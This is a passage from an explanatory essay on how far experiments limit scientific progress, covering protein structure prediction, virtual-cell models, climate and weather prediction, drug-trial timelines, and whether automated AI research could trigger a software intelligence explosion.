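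AlphaFold's predictions were so good that one assessor wondered whether the team had cheated. Lupas and colleagues had X-ray data for a protein but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure. Such data record how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction, but not how the scattered waves line up, so researchers often need a nearly correct structure to start from. AlphaFold's prediction was accurate enough for them to solve the structure. This was better evidence than a high score because nobody had known the structure beforehand.

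Protein structure prediction is an exception to Kelly's remark about matching the rate of the target. Proteins fold in milliseconds, and the slow part was measuring their shapes. CASP14's prediction season lasted only about three months because it tested dozens of proteins in parallel, using measurements that laboratories were making anyway. AlphaFold takes about a minute to predict the shape of a chain of 384 amino acids, which is slower than a protein folds but about half a million times faster than a year of laboratory work. Predicted structures are now available for almost every known protein, according to *Resurgence of magnetic resonance techniques in the era of AlphaFold*.

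In 2008, Kelly mocked a scenario whose first step was an AI working out within hours how artificial proteins fold. AlphaFold has since achieved part of that step. Its 11 days of training came after decades of experiments and several years of development, so the data Kelly insisted on were necessary. AlphaFold predicts a protein's finished shape, but not how the protein folds into it or how the shape changes with conditions. It is also much less accurate when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare, and an artificial protein may have no natural relatives.

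The AI in the scenario also had to work backwards from a task to a protein that could do it. Other programs now do some of this. In 2023 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported that about 19 per cent of the proteins it designed to stick to chosen targets did so in the laboratory. If each design succeeds or fails independently, someone who orders 20 has a 98.5 per cent chance of getting at least one that works. A single order could therefore be enough for a task this simple, but nobody has designed proteins that assemble themselves into a machine for building better machines.

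### Predicting what a cell will do

Biologists would like a similar program for whole cells. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which can form about 200 million pairs, too many for anyone to test the effect of altering each pair. A "virtual cell" is a model meant to predict such effects. Most current ones are trained on experiments that alter one or two genes and then measure the activity of thousands of others.

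Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models on experiments that had boosted 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. They trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then compared their predictions for the remaining pairs with the sum of the two single-gene effects. For example, if boosting one gene raises a third gene's activity by two units and boosting another raises it by one, addition predicts that boosting both will raise it by three. All seven models had larger errors than addition.

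Adding the effects of single gene changes can't predict surprises, where two changes together do more or less than their sum, and these are a major reason to test pairs. But the deep models were no better at finding surprises than a baseline that assumed nothing would change. For single genes missing from the training data, none of the deep models that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues could test consistently beat a simple linear formula, or even the average result of all the other gene changes. Giving the linear formula data from the same kind of experiment on a different type of cell helped most. This suggests that a lack of experiments limits prediction more than a lack of computing power does, as Kelly would expect.

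The results from 2026 are somewhat better for the complex models. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets. PerturbNet was clearly the best at predicting which genes an untested change would affect most, and its lists overlapped with the real ones by 56 per cent on average. Simple baselines remained competitive at predicting the effects of changes to pairs of genes, especially when the training data included changes to each gene on its own. No method consistently predicted how a different type of cell would respond.

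The choice of score can also decide which model ranks highest. Most genes barely react when one other gene changes, so a model can look accurate by predicting no change. Li and colleagues found correlations above 0.95 between predicted and real gene activity in most of their data, even for models that failed to find the affected genes. In *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators often copy a model's single prediction many times and treat the copies as separate cells. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, this makes a standard test statistic about 7.6 times too large, so tiny predicted effects look significant.

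Panagopoulos and colleagues limited the effect of this error and compared eight methods. The best overall was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used a catalogue of known gene functions and beat both a simple linear method and more complex neural networks. The simplest methods are no longer best in every comparison, but extra complexity still doesn't reliably help. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review from April 2026, says "the jury is still out" on whether large pretrained models beat linear baselines.

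The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, now runs an annual contest inspired by CASP, with new measurements each year. The 2026 task, described in Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), is to predict responses in kinds of cells the model wasn't trained on. Altering a gene in cultured cells and measuring the result usually takes days or weeks, so if a model made good predictions, people could confirm them fairly quickly. Testing time therefore isn't the main obstacle to virtual cells.

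### Outside the tested range

A model that passes every test can still fail under conditions that the tests didn't cover. Suppose two formulas describe how a cell responds to a dose *x* of some drug:

*y* = *x* and *y* = *x*/(1 + *x*/100)

At a dose of 1, the two formulas predict responses of 1 and 0.99. At a dose of 100, they predict 100 and 50. If each reading has an error of 5 per cent, it would take about 150 readings at the low dose to favour the right formula by 20 to 1, while one reading at the high dose would be more than enough. Each low-dose reading distinguishes the formulas so weakly that a modeller could easily choose the wrong one and never notice. Learned models have the same problem, because many parameter settings can fit the training data about equally well and still disagree on other inputs.

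In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and their colleagues removed all category 3 to 5 hurricanes from the training data of a learned weather model. The model then forecast category 5 storms as much weaker than they were. It did better when they removed the strong storms from only one part of the world, apparently because it could learn from those elsewhere.

A simulation can replace an experiment more safely when it stays close to past tests. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. Its weapons laboratories instead check ageing warheads with simulations, smaller experiments and the records of more than 1,000 earlier explosions. A radically new design would be further from those records. DeBardeleben, who works at one of these laboratories, argues more generally in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) that a validated simulation can rule out many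 candidates before anyone does an experiment, but that people need data from the world to know where to trust it.

### Waiting for the climate

Kelly's claim fits long-term climate change much better than it fits proteins. In 2019 Zeke Hausfather and his colleagues checked 17 projections of global warming published between 1970 and 2007. Ten agreed with what had happened since. Fourteen agreed after the researchers corrected for the actual amounts of greenhouse gases and other influences, which the physics in the models couldn't predict. This was a real test, but it took from about ten to nearly fifty years, depending on the projection.

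Climate scientists can avoid some of the wait to check a model by using volcanic eruptions, which test how it responds over a year or two. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in June 1991, James Hansen's group at NASA used a climate model to predict that the haze would cool the Earth by about half a degree Celsius, and by late 1992 it had.

For slower changes, scientists can test a model against the distant past instead of waiting a century to check its forecast. The American climate model CESM2 predicted that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by more than 5 °C, which is higher than most estimates. In 2021 Jiang Zhu and his colleagues used it to simulate the last ice age, and the simulated Earth was about 11 °C colder than before the industrial era. Evidence from sediments and ice suggests the real difference was about 6 °C, so the simulated climate was probably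 too sensitive.

But the ice age had enormous ice sheets and less carbon dioxide than today, so a model could reproduce its climate correctly and still be wrong about a hotter world. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the likely eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.5 to 4 °C. Better analysis of old records might narrow that range, but observing the full warming would still take many centuries because the deep ocean warms so slowly.

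### Chaos

Some predictions fail even if the model is perfect. In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, reran part of a simple weather simulation using a number from an earlier printout. He typed 0.506, but the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run followed the old one at first, but within about two months of simulated weather the two no longer resembled each other. A system is chaotic if tiny differences grow exponentially like this.

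Suppose the error in a forecast starts at *e* and doubles every *T* days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *E*. The forecast is then useful for

*T* log₂(*E*/*e*)

days. If *T* is two days and the starting error is a hundredth of the useless level, this gives about 13 days. Measuring the starting weather twice as accurately adds two more days, and measuring it ten times as accurately adds less than a week. Computing power isn't in the formula. A better computer can reduce the errors that come from an imperfect model, but it can't supply missing measurements of today's air.

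The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. An error in the position of a thundercloud can double within hours. Lorenz argued in 1969 that measuring ever finer details would therefore extend forecasts by less and less. If the first improvement adds four days and each later one adds 0.6 times as much as the one before, even infinitely many improvements add only 4/(1 − 0.6), or ten days. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and his colleagues estimated from simulations that day-to-day weather outside the tropics can't be predicted more than about two weeks ahead.

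That limit may not be final. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions and got useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead. But they chose those conditions using the weather that followed, which a forecaster wouldn't know. Other researchers have found that learned weather models don't reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so GraphCast may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

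Chaos affects averages much less than individual events. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Climate models rely on this when they predict average conditions decades ahead. The motion of atoms is also chaotic, so two simulations of the same protein with slightly different starting positions soon diverge, but averages over many runs can still agree on how long the protein takes to fold.

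## How much of the time a new drug takes is biology, and how much is procedure?

Nobody can simulate a patient well enough to find out whether a new drug works, so companies must test it on people. Those tests and the regulator's decision usually take a decade, on top of the several years it takes to find the drug. Part of the wait is biological, because diseases take time to get better or worse. The rest is spent finding volunteers, getting permission and deciding what to do next.

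### Where the years go

Drug companies normally run trials in three phases. In Phase I they look for a safe dose, often in a few dozen healthy volunteers. In Phase II they look for signs that the drug works in patients, and in Phase III they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives these averages, which come from older industry data:

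| Stage | Average time | What mostly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a compound | 4.5 years | Laboratory work, much of it trial and error |
| Tests before the first human trial | 1 year | Biology, since some harm takes months to appear in animals |
| Phase I | 1.5 years | Raising the dose in cautious steps |
| Phase II | 2.5 years | Recruitment and follow-up |
| Phase III | 2.5 years | Recruitment and follow-up |
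| Submission to launch | 1.5 years | Review by regulators |

The stages in the last four rows add up to eight years, but they now take longer. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) puts clinical development at 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) found a median of 8.3 years for 405 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2010 and 2020. Some of the difference may arise because Brown and colleagues timed each drug from its first human trial, while industry totals can include planning.

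Some of the decade passes between trials, while a company studies its results, raises money and plans. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) puts these gaps at 17 months per drug in 2024, down from 32 in 2022. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that they grew by three months in 2025. Much of this time goes to reading and planning that an AI could do quickly, and none of it is spent waiting on biology.

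Enrolment means finding patients who qualify and agree to take part. It took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials. It overlaps with follow-up, because the first patients are already taking the drug while the last are still joining.

If the gaps take a little over a year and a half and the review takes about a year, the trials themselves take roughly seven of the ten years. How much of that is biology depends on the disease. Elexacaftor, a drug for cystic fibrosis, improves patients' breathing within weeks, and its main trials measured lung function after only four weeks. It went from first human testing to approval in 1,043 days, and Brown and colleagues note that it met the usual standard of evidence. The same company's earlier cystic fibrosis drugs had each taken more than 2,000 days, so experience probably helped too.

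### Counting events

Trials take much longer when the outcome is a death or a heart attack, because researchers have to wait until enough of these events have happened. The number they need depends on the hazard ratio, which is the rate of events among treated people divided by the rate in the control group. If the drug cuts the rate of heart attacks by a fifth, the hazard ratio is 0.8.

Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* derives the number. With two groups of equal size and *D* events in total, the typical error in the logarithm of the hazard ratio is about 2/√*D*. To detect an effect reliably, researchers need that logarithm to be several times larger than its error, which leads to

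*D* = 4(*z*_α/2 + *z*_β)² / (ln HR)²

The two *z* values depend on how sure the researchers want to be. The usual choices are 1.96, which allows a 5 per cent chance of seeing an effect when there is none, and 0.84, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. Their sum is 2.80, and four times its square is 31.4. The logarithm of 0.8 is −0.223, and its square is 0.0498. Dividing 31.4 by 0.0498 gives about 630 events.

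The formula doesn't include the number of participants, which matters only because more people produce events sooner. If 2 per cent of participants have a heart attack each year, 10,000 people produce about 200 events a year and the trial takes a little over three years. With 40,000 people it takes less than ten months.

A more effective drug also shortens the trial. If the drug halved the rate of heart attacks, the trial would need only 65 events, but if it prevented a tenth of heart attacks, the trial would need more than 2,800. An AI that designed much more effective drugs would therefore save time in Phase III as well as in the laboratory.

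Those trial lengths assume that everyone joins on the first day. Suppose a company instead recruits 10,000 people a year and keeps recruiting until it has its 630 events. After *t* years it has 10,000*t* participants, who have taken part for *t*/2 years on average, so there have been about 100*t*² events. It reaches 630 after two and a half years, and recruiting four times as fast would only halve that time.

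The FIELD trial, which tested the drug fenofibrate in people with diabetes, shows how slowly the events a trial counts can occur. *The need for a large-scale trial of fibrate therapy in diabetes* reports that the organisers raised the number of participants from 8,000 to 9,795. They later realised that too few people would die of heart disease in five years to give a clear answer, so they decided to count non-fatal heart attacks too. Even then, they expected only about 1 per cent of participants to have either event each year. *Fenofibrate Intervention and Event Lowering in Diabetes (FIELD) study* gives their target as 500 events, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 22 per cent reduction. The results, published in 2005, showed a reduction of 11 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance.

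### Effects that take years to appear

The formula assumes that the drug works equally well throughout the trial. If a drug has no effect for the first five years, even a trial of a million people would show no difference between the groups after four years.

Aspirin seems to take years to prevent bowel cancer. The CAPP2 trial gave aspirin or a placebo to people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that makes bowel cancer much more likely. *Antiplatelet Agents for Cancer Prevention* reports that after an average of 29 months, the risk of a tumour was the same in both groups. *Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs in Colorectal Cancer Chemoprevention* reports that after an average of more than seven years, 40 of the 427 people given aspirin had developed bowel cancer, compared with 58 of the 434 given a placebo. People in the aspirin group had taken it for only about two years on average,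 so most of the wait came after treatment ended.

CAPP2 is only moderate evidence, because its result barely reached statistical significance. The *Japanese society for cancer of the colon and rectum (JSCCR) guidelines 2024* also warn that the number of participants researchers could still assess fell by about 40 per cent over 20 years. But other trials show the same delay before a benefit appears. *Cancer prevention with aspirin in hereditary colorectal cancer (Lynch syndrome)* cites a large trial in women that found no effect on cancer after ten years but less bowel cancer by 18 years. *UKCTOCS update* notes that in almost every trial that finds a benefit from cancer screening, deaths take several years to fall.

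### Eleven months for a vaccine

In 2020 two teams each took a COVID-19 vaccine from published genome to authorisation in 11 months. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years. Chinese scientists released the virus's genome on 11 January. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later and injected the first volunteer on 16 March. Pfizer and BioNTech began human tests in April. Both vaccines entered their final trials on 27 July. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked, Britain authorised it on 2 December, and the FDA followed on 11 December.

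Companies usually wait for the results of one phase before they pay for the next. For their Covid-19 vaccine, Pfizer and BioNTech put all the phases into one trial plan, and chose between their two leading candidates only days before the large trial began. Regulators read the data as they arrived instead of waiting for a finished application. Factories made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The US government helped pay for Moderna's trials, and in July 2020 it promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorised them. These steps shortened the procedure and cost a lot of money, some of which would have been wasted if the vaccines had failed.

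The 11 months don't include years of earlier work. Researchers studying a related virus, MERS, had already learnt how to hold the spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise.

Cases also accumulated quickly because so many people were catching the virus. Pfizer's trial had more than 43,000 participants and needed 164 cases of COVID-19. By mid-November it had 170, 162 of them in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. People on placebo were falling ill at a rate of about 7 per cent a year, and the researchers had counted cases for an average of only 46 days per person. At a tenth of that rate, the same number of cases would have taken about 15 months.

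Even so, no infection rate, however high, would have brought the application forward by much. The FDA wanted at least half of the participants to have two months of safety follow-up after their second dose, and the trial reached that point in the same week as its final count of cases.

Researchers could also have run a challenge trial, in which they infect volunteers on purpose instead of waiting for them to catch the virus. British researchers did infect 36 young volunteers, starting in March 2021, but only to study the infection, and by then several vaccines were in use. A challenge trial would have needed far fewer people, but a trial in young volunteers couldn't have shown whether a vaccine protected older people.

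### Trading certainty for time

When an outcome takes a long time to observe, researchers can use an earlier measurement in its place, called a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size instead of survival. Since 1992 the FDA has granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious diseases on this kind of evidence, usually on condition that the company later confirms the benefit. Brown and colleagues estimate that accelerated approval shortens development by three years, with a margin of error of a year and a half. Some of that difference may be due to the drugs themselves, because a drug with a striking early effect would probably have moved quickly anyway.

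The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known case of a surrogate that failed. In the 1980s doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them to prevent deaths. CAST randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

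The drugs reduced extra heartbeats, the surrogate measure, as doctors had hoped, but they could also trigger fatal heart rhythms. Although extra beats predicted death, this didn't show what a drug that removed them would do. Using the surrogate hadn't saved much time either, because the deaths gave a clear answer within a year.

The amount of HIV in a patient's blood was a much better surrogate. In March 1996 the FDA approved the HIV drug indinavir after a 42-day review, based on virus levels and counts of immune cells. In a trial of 1,156 patients reported in 1997, 6 per cent of those who took indinavir with two older drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 11 per cent of those who took only the older drugs. HIV causes AIDS, so a drug that removes most of the virus is likely to help unless it also does serious harm.

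Other cases take years to settle. *Accelerating Drug Development*, by Smith, Hart and colleagues, describes how the lung-cancer drug sotorasib won US approval about 2.8 years after its first human trial began, on the evidence that tumours shrank in about 36 per cent of patients. In the follow-up trial, it delayed the cancer's growth by about a month compared with chemotherapy, but patients didn't live longer. In December 2023 the FDA declined to grant full approval and asked for another trial.

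A surrogate can also make a useful drug look worthless. In the CAPP2 trial, aspirin didn't reduce the number of early, benign growths in the first 29 months. Anyone who had judged the drug by those growths would have given up on it before it appeared to prevent cancer.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

AI has so far saved the most time before the first human trial. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an Insilico Medicine project on pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, that took 18 months to reach a compound ready for preclinical testing, instead of the usual five or six years. Insilico announced the compound, now called rentosertib, in February 2021. Its first trial in patients, which enrolled 71 people and lasted 12 weeks, was published more than four years later. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 patients on the highest daily dose and fell by an average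 of 20 millilitres among the 17 on placebo. This is encouraging, but the groups were tiny and lung capacity is a surrogate for survival.

In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed how AI-discovered drugs had done in trials up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 that had finished Phase I, 21 had succeeded (88 per cent), compared with a usual rate of 40 to 65 per cent. Four of ten had succeeded in Phase II, which is about normal. Ten drugs is a small sample, so the true Phase II rate could plausibly be from 17 to 69 per cent.

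Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a similar pattern in more recent trials. AI-enabled drugs at small companies succeeded in Phase I 75 per cent of the time, well above the rate for comparable drugs, and did about as well as those drugs in Phase II. Too few had finished Phase III to analyse. Roland calls the sample relatively small, and it includes drugs for which AI only helped choose the target or the disease. Phase I mostly tests safety, so both sets of results suggest that AI produces safer molecules, but they don't show that it picks better ways to treat a disease.

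One arguably AI-discovered drug, the psoriasis pill zasocitinib, has finished Phase III. Chemists found it with the help of physics simulations and machine learning, and in December 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced that the pill had met its goals in two large trials.

A higher success rate doesn't shorten any trial. If Phase I success rose from 50 to 75 per cent and nothing else changed, companies would get one and a half times as many approved drugs from the same number of attempts, but each would still take about ten years. Roland says AI has had no visible effect on overall speed yet.

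AI could even make recruitment slower. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the supply of volunteers is limited, and that treatments tailored to small groups of patients would divide it further. Brown and colleagues found that drugs for rare diseases take about a year and a half longer than other drugs, despite smaller trials, and suggest that difficulty finding patients is one reason.

### Faster rules or present safeguards?

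Regulators have recently tried to shorten several of these waits. In June 2025 the FDA announced a scheme to review selected drugs in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. In September 2025 China introduced a 30-working-day review for some trial applications. Britain wants hospitals and companies to set trials up within 150 days, according to Clinical Trials Arena. These changes affect only small parts of the decade a new drug takes. If the FDA reviewed every drug instantly, a ten-year programme would still take about nine years.

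In February 2026 the FDA's leaders announced a larger change in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The agency would now normally accept one successful pivotal trial (a main trial that supports an approval), together with other supporting evidence, instead of the traditional two. A useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking beneficial by luck in one trial, but only a 1 in 1,600 chance in both of two trials. A single larger trial with a stricter threshold could protect equally well against luck, but not against a flaw in how that trial was run. Companies often run their two trials at the same time, so dropping one saves money and volunteers more reliably than it saves time.

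The FDA has also proposed a route for treatments designed for a single patient. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy that they and their partners had made for his mutation in about six months. No ordinary trial was possible, because he may have been the only person who needed it.

The best argument for faster procedures is that people die while they wait for a drug that works. If a drug will save 10,000 lives a year, each month of delay means more than 800 deaths. These deaths are harder to notice than deaths from a bad drug, so regulators may give them too little weight. Much of the delay, including the idle months between trials, also protects nobody. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, doctors used short forms and routine hospital records to test COVID-19 treatments. They enrolled their first patient on 19 March 2020, and by 16 June they had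 shown in more than 6,000 patients that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths.

Most trials have moved in the opposite direction. Procedures per trial rose from 187 to 301, while the number of patients rose only from 597 to 737, according to Tufts University figures presented by CTTI (2026), an American partnership that works to improve trials. TransCelerate (2026), an industry group, reports that the average late-stage trial now collects more than 5.9 million data points, 67 per cent more than in 2020. Some of this may be useful, but it is hard to believe that it makes patients that much safer.

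The case for the present safeguards is that drugs can cause harms nobody predicted, as in CAST and the trial of hormone therapy. Some harms take time to appear. In 1993 American researchers gave fialuridine, a hepatitis drug, to 15 patients. After about two months several of them developed liver failure, and five died. Earlier, shorter trials had given no clear warning. Other harms are too rare for any normal trial to detect reliably. A side effect that occurs in one person in 50,000 has only a one-in-three chance of appearing among 20,000 people who get a vaccine, so monitoring has to continue after approval.

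Some safeguards take almost no time. In March 2006 doctors in London gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412, at a dose 500 times lower than one that had seemed safe in monkeys. They injected the men about ten minutes apart. Within two hours all six were seriously ill, and their organs began to fail, though all survived. If the doctors had waited until the afternoon to treat the second man, they would probably have harmed only one.

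## What happens where the whole experiment runs on a computer?

Some fields need nothing from outside a computer. DeBardeleben's examples are pure mathematics, parts of theoretical computer science, and formal methods (proving that software or hardware does what it should). In these fields both the candidates and the tests can be software, so the latency of an experiment is just the time its program takes to run. Even a large serial depth needn't take long, since a thousand ten-second experiments in a row take less than three hours.

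But some programs run for months, and computing power is expensive. Both limits matter most in AI research, where better AI might speed up the research that produces it.

### Programs that improve programs

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, pairs a language model with an automatic evaluator. One of its problems is to collect as many lists of 0s, 1s and 2s as possible without any three forming a line. Three lists form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different.

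A person first writes the evaluator, a short program that scores any collection. The language model then reads some of the best programs so far for building collections and writes a new one. The evaluator runs the new program and scores what it builds, and the better programs join the pool for the next round. Most new programs are useless, but this hardly matters because the evaluator rejects them quickly.

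FunSearch found a collection of 512 lists of eight digits, up from the previous best of 496. Any two lists have exactly one third list that completes a line, so a computer can verify the result by checking all 130,816 pairs. DeBardeleben adds that FunSearch also produced the largest improvement in 20 years to a lower bound on how fast these collections grow as the lists get longer.

AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, works on a wider range of problems. The ordinary way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of numbers takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 for complex numbers. It also found improvements that cut the training time of a language model by 1 per cent, according to Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

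This method works only if someone can write a fast and reliable evaluator. A program can easily count multiplications, but nobody can write one that scores theories of ageing without data from ageing animals.

### A burst of record graphs

The degree–diameter problem has an evaluator of this kind. Suppose an engineer wants to connect as many computers as possible, with at most 12 cables on each, so that a message can get between any two of them in at most five hops. The maximum number of cables per computer is the degree, and the maximum number of hops is the diameter. Each computer has at most 12 neighbours, each of which has at most 11 others, and so on for five hops, so the network can't have more than 193,261 computers. Nobody knows how close a network can get to this limit.

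In June 2026 the largest known network for this case grew to 34,992 points. *New lower bounds for the degree/diameter problem* (Mizuno, 2026) describes finding it, along with a record for 16 cables and five hops, in about six days of conversation with ChatGPT through its ordinary web page. Mizuno steered the search but apparently didn't suggest the parts of the construction. A computer can check such a network in roughly a minute by tracing the routes from every point, which takes about 15 billion simple steps.

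Mathematicians maintain a table of the largest known networks for 126 combinations of degree and diameter. DeBardeleben counted 192 record replacements in the table's update log between the start of 2026 and 7 October, covering 80 of the 126 combinations. At least 112 of these therefore replaced a record also set in 2026.

DeBardeleben warns that the timing doesn't prove AI caused the burst, and that the log is incomplete for earlier years. Specialists were also working on the problem. *Non-Isomorphic Optimal Cayley Graphs* (2026) cites a July 2026 paper by Marston Conder on the largest networks of one highly symmetric kind, and Conder had already found many such networks by 2011. Mizuno's case is better evidence than the total because it documents what the AI contributed, but it accounts for only two records. To settle the question, someone would have to find out how each of the 192 updates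 was made.

### Training runs as experiments

AI research is harder to speed up than the search for networks because its tests take much more computing power. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually train one model with it and one without, then compare them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went on experiments and 10 per cent on the final training of its products.

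A training run also has a serial part. Each step adjusts the model's parameters, starting from the values the last step left, much as each step of a molecular simulation starts from the last positions of the atoms. More chips let the model process more text per step, but beyond some point the extra text hardly improves the adjustment. The main training phase of the most powerful models takes several months, according to Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

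Eth and Davidson think this wait could shrink. If a discovery made training 30 times as efficient, a company could use part of the gain to finish three times sooner and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective computing power. Suppose the first run takes a time *T* and each later run takes a fraction *k* of the time of the one before. Then all the runs together, however many there are, take at most

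*T*/(1 − *k*)

If the first run takes two months, this is 20 months when *k* is 0.9 and eight months when *k* is 0.75.

The sum is correct, but it assumes that *k* stays below 1 forever. If *k* is 0.75, the 21st run would take less than five hours and would still have to produce a better model than the 20th. Any efficiency that a company uses to finish sooner can't also be used to make the model better. Eth and Davidson accept that there may not be enough efficiency for both, though they expect training time to delay rapid progress rather than prevent it.

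### When a small run stands in for a large one

Researchers avoid most full-size runs by training small models and extrapolating. This often works because a model's error tends to fall smoothly as computing power increases. Eth and Davidson mention that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

Small runs mislead when one method improves faster with size than another. Let *C* be the computing power of a run, as a multiple of the smallest run, and suppose two methods have these errors (the numbers are invented):

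A: 1.00 × *C*^(−0.05)

B: 1.10 × *C*^(−0.07)

In the smallest run, B's error is 10 per cent higher than A's, so a researcher who stopped there would drop B. But B overtakes A at about 117 times that size, and at 1,000 times its error is 4 per cent lower. With a second pair of runs at ten times the smallest size, the researcher would have seen the gap shrink to 5 per cent, a sign that B might overtake A in larger runs. The researcher therefore needs small runs of several sizes, with little enough noise to show the trend.

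Real methods seem to differ in this way. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that better algorithms made the main phase of training about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. Over five years, these gains would compound to about 8 times and 98 times. A researcher with only small computers might therefore miss most of the value of a good idea, and some ideas might not help at all until someone builds larger computers.

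### Can more researchers make up for scarce computers?

Suppose AI could do everything that human AI researchers do. A company could run huge numbers of automated researchers. They would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run even more of them. Eth and Davidson call it a software intelligence explosion if progress keeps accelerating without new hardware. Sceptics reply that the automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computers to run their experiments.

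This dispute depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, and companies respond by using 2 per cent more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for research effort *F*, with computing power *K*, researchers *L*, elasticity σ and a weight γ between 0 and 1:

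*F* = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

(When σ is 1, this becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ).) The table shows how much research effort grows if the number of researchers rises but computing power doesn't, taking γ as a half:

| Elasticity | 100 times the researchers | 10,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times the effort | 2.00 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

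With an elasticity of 0.5, adding researchers can at most double the effort. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires improvements to get easier to find as algorithms get better. They consider this fairly implausible, because progress would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers.

They estimated the elasticity from the staff, wages and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate is 2.58 if the input is raw computing power, but −0.10 if the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

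The estimates conflict because computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, while the largest models grew so fast that the price of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power as it became cheaper, as they would if it could replace researchers. But they also spent a growing share on near-full-size experiments, despite the rising price, which suggests that they couldn't use researchers instead.

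Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess how much computing power was used for research. They assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that research used nine times as much as training, although the two sources may define research differently. A wrong ratio would matter little if it stayed constant. But assuming a constant ratio also fixes the number of full-size experiments, and Whitfill and Wu admit that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

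Eth and Davidson expect automated researchers to find ways to use less computing power. They could catch bugs before a run starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, or work on prompts and other improvements that need no large runs. More efficient algorithms would also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, although that helps less if useful experiments have to grow along with the best models.

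### Would progress sustain itself?

Even with enough computing power, each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Eth and Davidson measure this with *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of effort improves software enough to more than double effort again, and progress accelerates. They estimate *r* at 1 to 4 from past progress, but lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power was also growing then. If research is fully automated, hardware stays fixed and society does nothing to slow progress, they put the chance of an explosion in software progress at 30 to 60 per cent.

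Cunningham and colleagues looked for signs that this had already started. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

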